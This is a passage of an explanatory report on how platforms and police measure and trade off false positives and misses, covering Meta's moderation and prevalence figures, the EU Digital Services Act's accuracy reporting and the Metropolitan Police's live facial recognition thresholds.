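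The same arithmetic makes the first claim, that US mistakes halved by March 2025, less impressive. If Meta had removed half as much with the same accuracy, it would have made half as many mistakes. Social Media Today likewise noted, in a critique of the third-quarter report, that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. Meta also said that appeals and restored posts fell in early 2025, but fewer removals would reduce both.

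### Prevalence as a stand-in for misses

Meta measures the other kind of error by prevalence. Meta's *Prevalence* defines this as the share of *views* that went to violating posts, not the share of posts that are violating. If 20 of every 10,000 views are of violating posts, prevalence is 0.20%. Meta samples views from across each platform, and people label the viewed posts under its policies. It may sample more heavily where violations are more likely. Meta can give only an upper limit on prevalence for very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda.

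Before adopting this measure, the company stressed its proactive rate, the share of the violating content it acted on that it had found before anyone reported it. Facebook (2021) noted that this rate, by then above 97% for hate speech, "doesn't tell us what we are missing", whereas prevalence counts what people see "because we missed it". Prevalence is an improvement because a company that finds 97 posts itself, hears about three from users and misses 10,000 still has a proactive rate of 97%.

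Prevalence still doesn't measure Meta's miss rate, the share of harmful views it fails to prevent. If 20 views in 10,000 are of violating posts, Meta may have prevented another 180 (90% of the harmful views) or only another 20 (50%). Prevalence can also fall because Meta shows a post to fewer people without removing it.

The measure includes some views caused by delay. Facebook (2019) listed four reasons why people see violating posts: the posts have not yet been detected, a review is pending, a reviewer wrongly left them up, or nobody ever detects or reports them. Only the last two are misses in the ordinary sense. Since January 2025, Meta has waited for user reports before acting on lesser violations, which should also increase views before detection. The measure excludes private messages.

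Weighting by views makes sense if harm depends on how many people see a post. But Meta then counts false positives in posts and misses in views, so dividing the change in one by the change in the other doesn't give an exchange rate between wrongful removals and missed posts, even for a quarter when Meta published both.

Most prevalence figures hardly moved after January 2025, with the exception of violent and graphic content on Facebook. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter, which Meta blamed on a spike in violating posts in March.

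| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and review procedures |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
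| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months. The new preference can't be assumed to explain the whole increase, because Meta also changed how it labels its samples during that time. But Meta attributed the increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and said it had since taken steps to limit it. This is the clearest evidence that Zuckerberg's trade-off was real and that Meta caught less bad stuff as a result.

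### Rules and thresholds that changed together

Meta's main defence of the new policy is that mistakes fell while prevalence stayed largely the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* excludes the January changes, so it covers a clean "before" period. The digital rights group SMEX (2025) objects that the figures before and after aren't comparable, because Meta changed both what counts as a violation and how it enforces its rules at the same time.

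The objection is right wherever Meta rewrote the rules. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 views go to posts that break the old hate speech rules, and the new rules allow 40% of those posts. Prevalence drops from 0.10% to 0.06%, although users see exactly what they saw before. If Meta also enforces less, and views of posts that break the old rules rise by half, to 150, only 90 of those views are of posts that break the new rules. Meta could then truthfully report that prevalence had barely changed, from 0.10% to 0.09%.

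SMEX also argues that prevalence understates harm because Meta's filters now detect fewer violations. This doesn't follow, because Meta estimates prevalence by labelling sampled views, so a violating post counts whether or not a filter detected it. The objection is also weaker for violent and graphic content, which wasn't among the subjects on which Meta announced looser rules.

If Meta starts allowing a kind of post but its filters keep removing it, those removals become mistakes and precision falls. So narrower rules alone wouldn't have produced the improvement Meta reports, though turning off its least precise filters could have.

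Meta's answer doesn't meet the objection for hate speech, because the figure it relies on is measured under the new rules. Meta could settle the matter by labelling stored samples of views from 2024 and 2025 under both the old rules and the new. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures prevalence with labels from a language model. Such a model could presumably apply a second rulebook to the same sample for little more than the cost of running it again.

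Outsiders can use the same definitions over time, but they see only public posts. Christopher, in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, reports an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a non-profit, which found that violent threats and hate against US politicians on Facebook quadrupled after January 2025. That fits a rise in misses much better than "largely unchanged". It could also mean that people wrote more threats, and politicians' pages are a tiny and unusually hostile part of Facebook. Meta has rejected claims that the changes led to more antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

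The underlying problem is that outsiders lack access to the data. Meta's *Sharing results* says the company's enforcement report gives people "access to the same data we use to measure our progress internally", but they get only the totals, not the sampled posts or the labels. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021) records a promise to have an outside auditor validate the published numbers, on the grounds that no company should "grade its own homework". Those numbers did not yet include precision, which outsiders have to take on trust apart from the accuracy figures that EU law requires.

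### Language models as enforcers and judges

In 2026 Meta began replacing reviewers with language models. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that by June the models were handling about half of review requests. Meta says that on average the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If so, both kinds of error fell, which would mean that detection improved and that Meta didn't just change the threshold. But Meta did not give the underlying error rates, and a 13% cut would lower a 10% error rate only to 8.7%.

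Some Meta employees disagree. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises interviews in which staff told the *Guardian* that the systems often remove harmless posts and struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English. The staff and the company may both be right, since moderation can improve on average while getting worse in some languages.

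Meta also announced in March 2026 that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next report. In that report, Meta credits language models with cutting the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. They may well have done so, but if the model that labels the sample overlooks the same violations as the model that removes posts, those violations won't be counted as misses. Meta could rule this out by publishing how often people agree with the model's labels.

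Automation also makes appeal data less useful. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people who appeal a wrongful ban often get another AI decision. A low rate of successful appeals might then show only that two similar systems agree. Even before this, appeals and restorations didn't correspond exactly. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, users can't appeal some removals made for extreme safety reasons, and Meta restores some posts without an appeal.

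The precision figure covers content, so it probably leaves out mistaken actions against whole accounts. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of the coalition's national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said the next day that its network security systems had reacted to an AI tool.

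In Brazil that month, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts during the election. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. The electoral court had already threatened to fine Meta 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day for unequal treatment, and it now gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate. Prosecutors later told the court that Meta still hadn't fully explained how its AI tool treats content about each candidate.

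## The EU's compulsory accuracy figures for content moderation

Meta publishes its precision figures by choice, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish error figures for their automated moderation. The act has applied in full since February 2024. In 2026 the largest platforms began to report precision and recall together in a common format, which should let outsiders see both kinds of error in the same system. However, outsiders can show with arithmetic alone that some of the first figures can't mean what they seem to mean.

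### What the law requires

Article 15 of the DSA requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Under Article 42, very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also break these indicators down by each of the EU's 24 official languages. A filter might work well in English but miss most hate speech in Maltese, and an overall average would hide the difference.

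At first, platforms chose their own reporting formats. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, which covers data from 1 July 2025 onwards. It has fields for accuracy, precision and recall, each a number between 0 and 1. Very large platforms fill it in every six months.

The instructions require platforms to give separate figures for each classifier, justify their choice of indicator and describe how they calculated it. Platforms must also publish a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views, which Meta calls prevalence. A platform that complied would reveal a great deal about its errors, but it wouldn't have to publish a numerical threshold or its results at any other threshold. The instructions also don't define precision or recall, or specify how to draw the sample or who should judge whether a post broke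 the rules.

### The first comparable figures

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the new format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table gives the overall accuracy, precision and recall that eight platforms reported. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Misses per false positive | Implied share of violations in the sample |
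|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | 22 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | 12 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | 7 | 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | 1.8 | 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | 0.8 | Over 100% |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | 2.7 | 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 7 | 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 4,200 | 1% |
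| YouTube (ads) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 0.01 | 59% |

Few platforms complied with the language rule. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. (The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, reporting 22 languages in one passage and a breakdown by country in another.) Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of posts, so it used countries as a stand-in. But a single figure for Belgium, which has three official languages, could hide a filter that fails in one of them.

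### How many misses for each false positive

Write $p$ for precision and $r$ for recall. For each violation that a filter catches, it misses $(1-r)/r$ others and wrongly flags $(1-p)/p$ harmless posts. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{\text{misses}}{\text{false positives}} = \frac{1-r}{r} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For every 10,000 violating posts, Facebook's filters would miss 4,800 and remove about 217 harmless posts, or 22 misses for each false positive. Snapchat's would miss 500 and remove about 606 harmless posts, or 0.8 misses for each false positive. YouTube's filters for user content would miss 9,985 and remove two or three harmless items.

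Facebook's ratio fits Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that Meta would rather miss some violations than remove innocent posts. But the ratio only compares how many errors of each kind occur, so it doesn't show that Meta considers a wrongful removal 22 times as bad as a miss. Working out how Meta weighs the two errors would require figures for at least one other setting, which the reports don't include.

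The ratios would be hard to compare between platforms even as counts. Recall is the share of all violations that a filter catches, and each platform has to decide which violations to include. It could search a random sample of everything users post, or only the posts that its software or users had already flagged. The second method takes much less work, but it leaves out every violation that was never flagged. If a filter catches 94 of 100 flagged violations, and another 100 were never flagged, its recall is 94% by the second method and 47% by the first.

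### Working out what the platforms sampled

The three figures together contain a clue about which method a platform used. For each violation in the sample, a filter makes $1-r$ misses and $r(1-p)/p$ false positives on average. All errors together make up $1-a$ of the sample, where $a$ is accuracy. If the three figures come from the same sample, the share of violations in it must therefore be

$$\frac{1-a}{(1-r) + r(1-p)/p}$$

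If the figures share a sample, violations make up 96% of TikTok's. That is implausibly high for TikTok posts as a whole, so TikTok probably tested its filters on posts already flagged as suspicious. The same probably applies to X and Pinterest, where the share is about three quarters. On Facebook and Instagram it is below 2%, which is much closer to what a random sample of posts might contain.

A lower recall figure in the table does not necessarily mean worse filters. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube's user content have the three lowest recall figures and also the three lowest implied shares of violations. TikTok's filters may be better than Facebook's, or Facebook's recall may be lower because it counts violations that TikTok's method would never find. A regulator that praised high recall would reward platforms for choosing an easy sample.

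### Why near-perfect accuracy means little

Facebook and Instagram report an accuracy of 1.0000, although by their own figures their filters miss 48% and 27% of violations, respectively. Accuracy can be this high despite the misses because violations are rare, as with Wei and colleagues' keyword filter.

YouTube's figures are the extreme case. If they come from one sample, about 1.08% of the items in it were violations. In a sample of a million items, the filters would have caught 16 of about 10,800 violations and wrongly removed two or three harmless items. Their accuracy would be 98.92%, the same as that of a system that removed nothing.

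Snap's *Transparency Report* for the first half of 2024 puts violating content at 0.01% of views on Snapchat, so doing nothing would have been the right decision for 99.99% of views. Snapchat must have calculated its filters' reported accuracy of 84% on a very different mix of content, so the lower figure doesn't show that the filters are worse than doing nothing.

### A recall of 0.0015

Trujillo and colleagues call YouTube's recall of 0.0015 for user content near-zero but don't explain it. The figure can hardly describe the whole platform. YouTube reported about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in those six months. If filters took all of those actions with a precision of 86%, that recall would mean they had missed about 17 billion violations, or 36 for each of YouTube's 479 million monthly users in the EU.

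YouTube may count a video as caught only if software removed it without human help, and count every video removed by a reviewer as a miss. That would explain the figure only if software made well under 1% of correct removals, but YouTube's report attributes a large share of its actions to automation alone. YouTube may instead have sampled content that was still online after the filters had run. Such a sample would contain almost nothing that the filters had caught, so recall would be close to zero even for an excellent filter. The number could also be a mistake. YouTube gave ranges in this part of its report where the template asks for averages, so the 0.0015 may be a summary of several values.

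### Figures that cannot come from one sample

Snapchat's three numbers contradict each other. Accuracy is lowest when the sample contains no harmless posts that the filter correctly left alone, since those can only raise it. Every item is then a correct removal, a false positive or a miss, and accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p}{p} + \frac{1-r}{r}}$$

A precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95 imply an accuracy of at least 0.896, but Snapchat reported 0.84. Rounding can't explain the gap, because accuracy would still be at least 0.887 if the true precision were 0.935 and the true recall 0.945.

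Averaging the results of several classifiers or countries, as Snapchat may have done, can't explain the discrepancy by itself. In any one sample, accuracy is at least $p + r - 1$, because false positives are no larger a share of the sample than of the removals, and misses are no larger a share of the sample than of the violations. The same bound holds for averages over many samples if all three measures use the same weights, so the average accuracy would be at least 0.89. Snapchat must have used different samples or different weights for the three measures, or made an error.

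Snap, the company behind Snapchat, published its report in February 2026 and replaced it on 1 April with *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). The regulation allows corrections but requires companies to highlight the changes and give reasons for them. Snap's download page gives both versions' release dates but no reason for the change.

Trujillo and colleagues gave Snapchat's report full marks for consistency, based on checks such as whether the numbers of actions agree. They recommend that software check every report against the template before publication. That software could easily also test whether accuracy, precision and recall are compatible, which would have flagged Snapchat's figures.

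### What Facebook's removals reveal about recall

Platforms are expected to explain their figures in the template's free-text fields, which allow up to 5,000 characters per answer. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, just before the template took effect, gives some background to Facebook's number. It lists three kinds of automation: rate limits that stop accounts from posting too fast, matching software that finds copies of material Meta has already banned, and AI models that judge new material. A single recall figure for all three averages very different tasks, which is why the instructions call for separate rows.

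The report also shows how much of the work people still did. In the EU, Facebook removed 23.8 million items of ordinary user content, and automation removed 81% of them. The share varied enormously:

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed by automation |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
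| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |

If nearly all these removals were correct, automation can't have caught more than about 11% of the posts that broke the rules on violence and incitement, because people removed the other 89%. For spam, the maximum is 99%. Spam made up 46% of all removals, so an overall recall figure could improve greatly just because spammers became more active.

Facebook's later recall of 52% describes its automated systems. The same data suggest that reviewers, acting on user complaints, may have removed many of the posts in the 48% that those systems missed. If so, less than 48% of violations stayed up. The filter's misses would include both posts that a reviewer removed after an hour and posts that stayed up for good, which are very different for users.

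### Two sets of books

The DSA offers a way to cross-check some of these numbers. Whenever a platform removes or restricts something, it must give the user a "statement of reasons" and send a copy to a public Transparency Database. The template and the database now use the same categories. The European Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that this would allow consistency checks at scale.

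Trujillo and colleagues ran such checks on 630 million statements. The table compares the two counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules. In principle, the counts should match.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
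| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| YouTube (ads) | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |

YouTube reported over 170 times as many actions against user content as it sent to the database. Snapchat's EU report also doesn't match Snap's general transparency report for the same six months, which counted about 10.5 million enforcements, roughly half the EU report's number. The two reports presumably count different things, but an outsider can't tell which count the precision figure applies to.

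The sources also differ on which decisions were automated, which matters more for error rates. Facebook's report describes extensive automated moderation, but Facebook marked none of its statements in the database as fully automated. Applying its 96% precision to all 171.8 million actions in its report would mean about 6.9 million mistakes in six months, while applying it only to the actions that the database lists as fully automated would mean none. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible given that X acted on the same day that users posted the content.

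Older reports had similar problems. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compares the sum of the categories in Instagram's first four DSA reports with the stated totals. In the first report, 71.4 million of 76.3 million removals belonged to none of the listed categories. Most of the gap may have been spam, which had no row until the second report, where it accounted for 29.6 million removals. By the fourth report, the gap had shrunk to about 148,000 removals.

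### Does the law ask for the wrong numbers?

Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute, a former data scientist on Canva's trust and safety team, thinks the DSA requires the wrong measures. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, he distinguishes operational metrics, such as the number of removals or appeals, from evaluation metrics, such as precision, recall and prevalence, which require someone to judge whether the decisions were right. He argues that the law requires almost only operational metrics.

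Davy illustrates the difference with Meta's removals for nudity and sexual activity, which roughly doubled in late 2024 to 66.6 million in a quarter. Users might have posted more of it, the filters might have improved, or Meta might have started removing more innocent posts. The number of appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that wrongful removals rose, but as with YouTube's removals in 2020, the appeals can't show by how much.

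The European Commission announced that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. This is good evidence that the right to appeal is useful, but it doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong.

According to Davy, the law took this form because its drafters started from what companies already published. A questionnaire from the 2020 consultation asked companies what their voluntary reports contained, and the list closely resembles the metrics that became compulsory. In 2019, independent experts advised Facebook to publish precision and recall, and the company replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures. The metrics are also written into the DSA itself, so regulators can't easily improve any that turn out to be flawed.

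Davy accepts that Article 15's accuracy indicators are an exception, but calls the information platforms have provided under it "essentially meaningless". He also says the implementing regulation "did not touch on metric definitions". He is right in the most important sense, because the regulation doesn't define the measures it names. But it does require precision and recall, the method behind them and a measure of exposure, so the law now requires considerably more evaluation than Davy's summary suggests. His complaint that Meta doesn't publish its precision is out of date, because Meta has published worldwide figures since the third quarter of 2025.

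The first harmonised reports support a narrower version of Davy's criticism. Platforms filled in the boxes for evaluation metrics, but the results were nearly impossible to compare because each platform could decide what to sample and count. Better definitions would help, since outsiders can compare recall only if every platform draws its sample the same way. Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025), an account of a workshop with 30 DSA experts, warns that rigid templates can encourage "cosmetic compliance" and recommends flexible guidance on methods. That worry is reasonable for long descriptions of a platform's risks but much less convincing for recall.

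### Auditors and researchers with access

Outsiders can show that a set of figures is inconsistent, but only someone with access to the underlying posts can work out the correct figures. The DSA gives that access to two groups. One is independent auditors, who must check each very large platform every year under Article 37. The platform must publish their report within three months of receiving it. The audit firm KPMG (2026) found that the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, both designated as very large platforms in 2024, had published no audit report by December 2025.

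The audits have so far added little information about error rates. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) describes how the company, which owns YouTube, responded to its auditors' recommendations for the year to May 2025. The operational recommendations cover terms and conditions, user notices, trusted flaggers (expert bodies whose reports get priority), recommender systems and risk assessment. None concerns the accuracy indicators in Article 15. The auditors may have examined the indicators and found them sound, or they may have checked only that Google had published some. The audit also came before the report with the recall of 0.0015. Davy finds that the first audit reports across platforms barely address how to measure whether moderation works.

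Article 40 gives researchers access to platform data. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that they can apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status, which lets them use a platform's internal data to study systemic risks and how well the platform limits them. They must belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge. Platforms must also let qualified researchers use data that is already public. EUbusiness' *Brussels says TikTok and Meta in breach of EU’s internet transparency rules* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to provide adequate access to public data.

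Researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data only since 29 October 2025, and no one appears to have used this access yet to recalculate a platform's precision or recall. A vetted researcher could ask YouTube for the labelled sample behind its recall figure and the sampling rule, which would settle whether the filters really miss nearly everything. With the filters' scores for the same items, the researcher could also count the misses and false positives YouTube would have had at other thresholds.

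## Police live facial recognition in Britain: a published threshold

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live facial recognition to look for wanted people in passing crowds. For every deployment, it publishes the number of alerts, the number of false alerts and the threshold, which is the score at which the system issues an alert. None of the AI companies and platforms discussed so far publishes the equivalent score for its own system. A national laboratory has also tested the Met's software at several thresholds, so outsiders can estimate the effect of a different threshold.

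### Comparing a crowd with a watchlist

*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on the Met's policy, describes how the system works. Before a deployment, officers compile a watchlist of photographs, mainly of people whom the police or courts are looking for. The software turns each face into a set of numbers that describe its features. Cameras then film people walking through a small area of a street or station entrance, and the software converts every face it detects in the same way. It compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist and produces a similarity score for each comparison.

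If a score is above the threshold, officers get an alert, compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. If there is no alert, the software immediately deletes the passer-by's data.

A false positive here is an alert on someone who isn't the person in the watchlist photograph. A miss occurs when someone on the watchlist walks past without triggering an alert.

### The laboratory test

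The Met and South Wales Police both used NeoFace, software from the Japanese company NEC. They had the software tested by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results.

NPL could not know who everyone in a real crowd was, so it recruited 405 volunteers, most of them through agencies for film extras and the rest from the police cadets. They walked repeatedly past the cameras at five real deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022, and staff scanned a barcode after each pass. NPL later replayed the video through the software. It counted misses with the volunteers on the watchlist, then counted false alerts with a watchlist of about 178,000 police photographs of other people, so any match with a volunteer had to be wrong. Each count covered about 4,000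 passes.

| Threshold | Watchlisted people recognised | Missed | False alerts with 178,000 photographs | Estimate for 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 6% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 12% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 15% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 18% | 0.05% | Under 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 21% | None | Under 0.004% |

The last column is there because a longer watchlist gives each passer-by more chances to resemble someone on it. NPL assumed that false alerts rise in proportion to the watchlist's length. The Met's watchlists in 2026 had 15,000 to 19,000 photographs, so under that assumption its false alert rates should be nearly twice those in the column.

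False alerts could still occur at 0.64, even though the test produced none. If the true rate were 0.075%, a test with 4,000 independent passes would still produce none about one time in 20. Scaled down to 10,000 photographs, that rate is roughly the 0.004% in the table. Each volunteer made about ten passes, so the passes weren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

Other settings besides the threshold also affect the error rates. When NPL let the software accept slightly poorer views of a face, recognition at a threshold of 0.60 rose from 85% to 89% and false alerts rose from 0.25% to 0.30%. This change gave a higher recognition rate and fewer false alerts than lowering the threshold to 0.58.

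### Differences by ethnicity and sex

The software recognised 91% of Asian volunteers, 89% of White volunteers and 86% of Black volunteers at a threshold of 0.60 with the looser face-detection settings. It recognised 90% of men and 87% of women. Black women had the lowest rate, 83%, against 90% for everyone else. NPL judged none of these differences statistically significant, though the p-value for Black women (0.051) was just above the usual limit of 0.05.

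False alerts were much less even. The table shows how many volunteers the software wrongly matched with at least one photograph.

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of all passes | 26% | 29% | 45% |

At 0.56, the system wrongly matched 16 women and 17 men, so there was no comparable gap between the sexes. NPL found the ethnic imbalance statistically significant at the two lowest thresholds but not at 0.60 or above. It concluded that the system treated groups equitably from 0.60 upwards, and recommended keeping the threshold in that range where possible.

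That conclusion depends on how NPL defined equitable. A system passed if the differences between groups weren't statistically significant, and with six people wrongly matched at 0.60, only an extreme imbalance would have failed. None of the six was White, although 42% of the volunteers were. That would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The higher threshold protects Black passers-by by making false alerts rare for everyone, but the software may still be worse at telling Black faces apart.

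### Why 0.64?

The Met used a threshold of 0.60 from January 2020 to June 2024 and 0.62 for two weeks in July. It has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. Its annual report for 2025, quoted in Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, says NPL found the system "accurate and balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender" at these thresholds.

This is a reason not to go below 0.60, but it doesn't explain why the Met went up to 0.64, where the software missed 21% of the volunteers' passes instead of 15%. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, doesn't explain it either. Its *Key performance metrics* (2022) advises forces to maximise true alerts while keeping false alerts to an acceptable level, and suggests a limit of one false alert per 1,000 people in most situations. The Met's false alert rate is about 300 times lower.

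Police forces can change the threshold without outside approval. No law sets one, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. In that article, Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the Met and nationally, suggests that police might lower the threshold during an emergency such as a terrorist attack. The Met's public record lists a threshold of 0.64 for every deployment from January to early September 2026.

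The threshold of 0.64 is public, like the challenge age in a British shop. But it is a similarity score, not a probability, so the formula that converts a threshold into a cost ratio doesn't work on it. It also can't be compared with Essex Police's published threshold of 55, which is evidently on a different scale.

### One face in 300,000, or one alert in 180

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment separately. The 240 or so between January and August add up to about 4.0 million faces, 2,370 alerts and 13 false alerts. The table shows these totals alongside figures from the annual report, which was still the latest on the Met's website in November 2026, and a figure for 2024 from the High Court judgment. The annual report's alert count comes from Jacques (2025), *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, and its other figures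 come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

| Period | Threshold | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face scanned | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to 10 September 2024 | Mostly 0.60 | Not given | Not given | 1 in 33,435 | 2.1% |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 0.64 | 2,077 | 10 | About 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% |
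| January to August 2026 | 0.64 | About 2,370 | 13 | About 1 in 310,000 | 0.5% |

The Met prefers the first of the two rates, the false-positive rate, which it gives as 0.0003%. This rate is tiny because its denominator includes everyone who walked past, nearly all of whom look nothing like anyone on the watchlist. The last column, one minus precision, divides the same 13 errors by 2,370 alerts instead of 4.0 million faces, so it is about 1,700 times larger.

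The false-positive rate measures how likely the cameras are to flag a passer-by by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, because that is the chance that the system has flagged the wrong person.

Precision also depends on how many wanted people pass by, as a British Transport Police trial showed. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the cameras scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. The trial's false-positive rate was almost exactly the Met's, but its precision was zero. The College of Policing's suggested limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces doesn't cap the share of alerts that are wrong either. At that rate, the Met would have had 4,000 false alerts in those eight months, well over half of all its alerts.

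The Met's officers decide which alerts were false. They can often check the person's identity, which is more reliable evidence than a moderator's opinion of a post. But the Met's 2026 record counts nearly 40 "unconfirmed" alerts as true. If all of those were wrong, about 2% of alerts would be false.

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that Black people also made up eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the street during the annual report's period. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past the cameras, which the Met doesn't record. On a simple one-sided test, eight out of ten would not be significant only if about half or more of the passers-by were Black, far above the Black share of London's population. The Met may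 have compared the ten with some other group, such as the people on its watchlists.

### The people the cameras miss

The deployment record has columns for true alerts, false alerts and arrests, but none for misses. When the software fails to recognise a wanted person, it immediately deletes their facial data and blurs their face on the officers' screens, as it does for any other passer-by. The Met deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and most of the video within 31 days. In an earlier case, the Court of Appeal called the automatic deletion of unmatched people's data "crucial" to protecting their privacy, but this deletion also removes the evidence anyone would need to count misses.

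The College of Policing says a force can measure its recognition rate only by "seeding" known people, such as its own staff, into the crowd and onto a test watchlist. NPL used this method. If the 79% recognition rate it found at a threshold of 0.64 applied to the Met's deployments in 2026, the roughly 2,357 true alerts would imply that people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed about 630 times.

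The real number of misses is probably higher. NPL's volunteers had new, high-quality photographs on the watchlist and were told not to look down at their phones. Wanted people may have old photographs on the watchlist and may have reason to hide their faces. Crowds also make recognition harder. On the busiest day of the test, at a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised 91% of taller volunteers but only 77% of those under 170 cm, probably because other people blocked the camera's view.

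In the Met's own figures, true alerts fell from about one for every 720 faces in 2024, before the new policy took effect, to one for every 1,700 in 2026. NPL's results suggest that raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 should cut true alerts by only about 7%, far less than the fall in the Met's figures. The Met may have gone to streets with fewer wanted people, changed who goes on the watchlist or counted faces differently. The software may also be missing many more people than the test predicted, and outsiders can't rule that out from the public record.

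An outsider can use the two thresholds and both error rates to try to work out how the Met weighs a miss against a false alert. At 0.60 instead of 0.64, the software would have recognised about 180 more wanted people in those eight months. At the Met's 2024 false-alert rate, it would also have produced about 107 more false alerts, so choosing 0.64 would imply that the Met considers a miss at most 0.6 times as bad as a false alert. On NPL's estimates, however, the lower threshold would have added about 1,000 false alerts, and the Met could consider a miss up to 5.5 times as bad and still choose 0.64. The figures therefore don't settle which error the Met thinks is worse, even in this unusually well-documented case.

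### The High Court case

The harm from a false alert varies. The Met says that officers didn't stop four of the ten people falsely matched in its annual report, spoke to the other six for under five minutes and arrested nobody because of a false alert. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, had a worse experience near London Bridge in February 2024. The system matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

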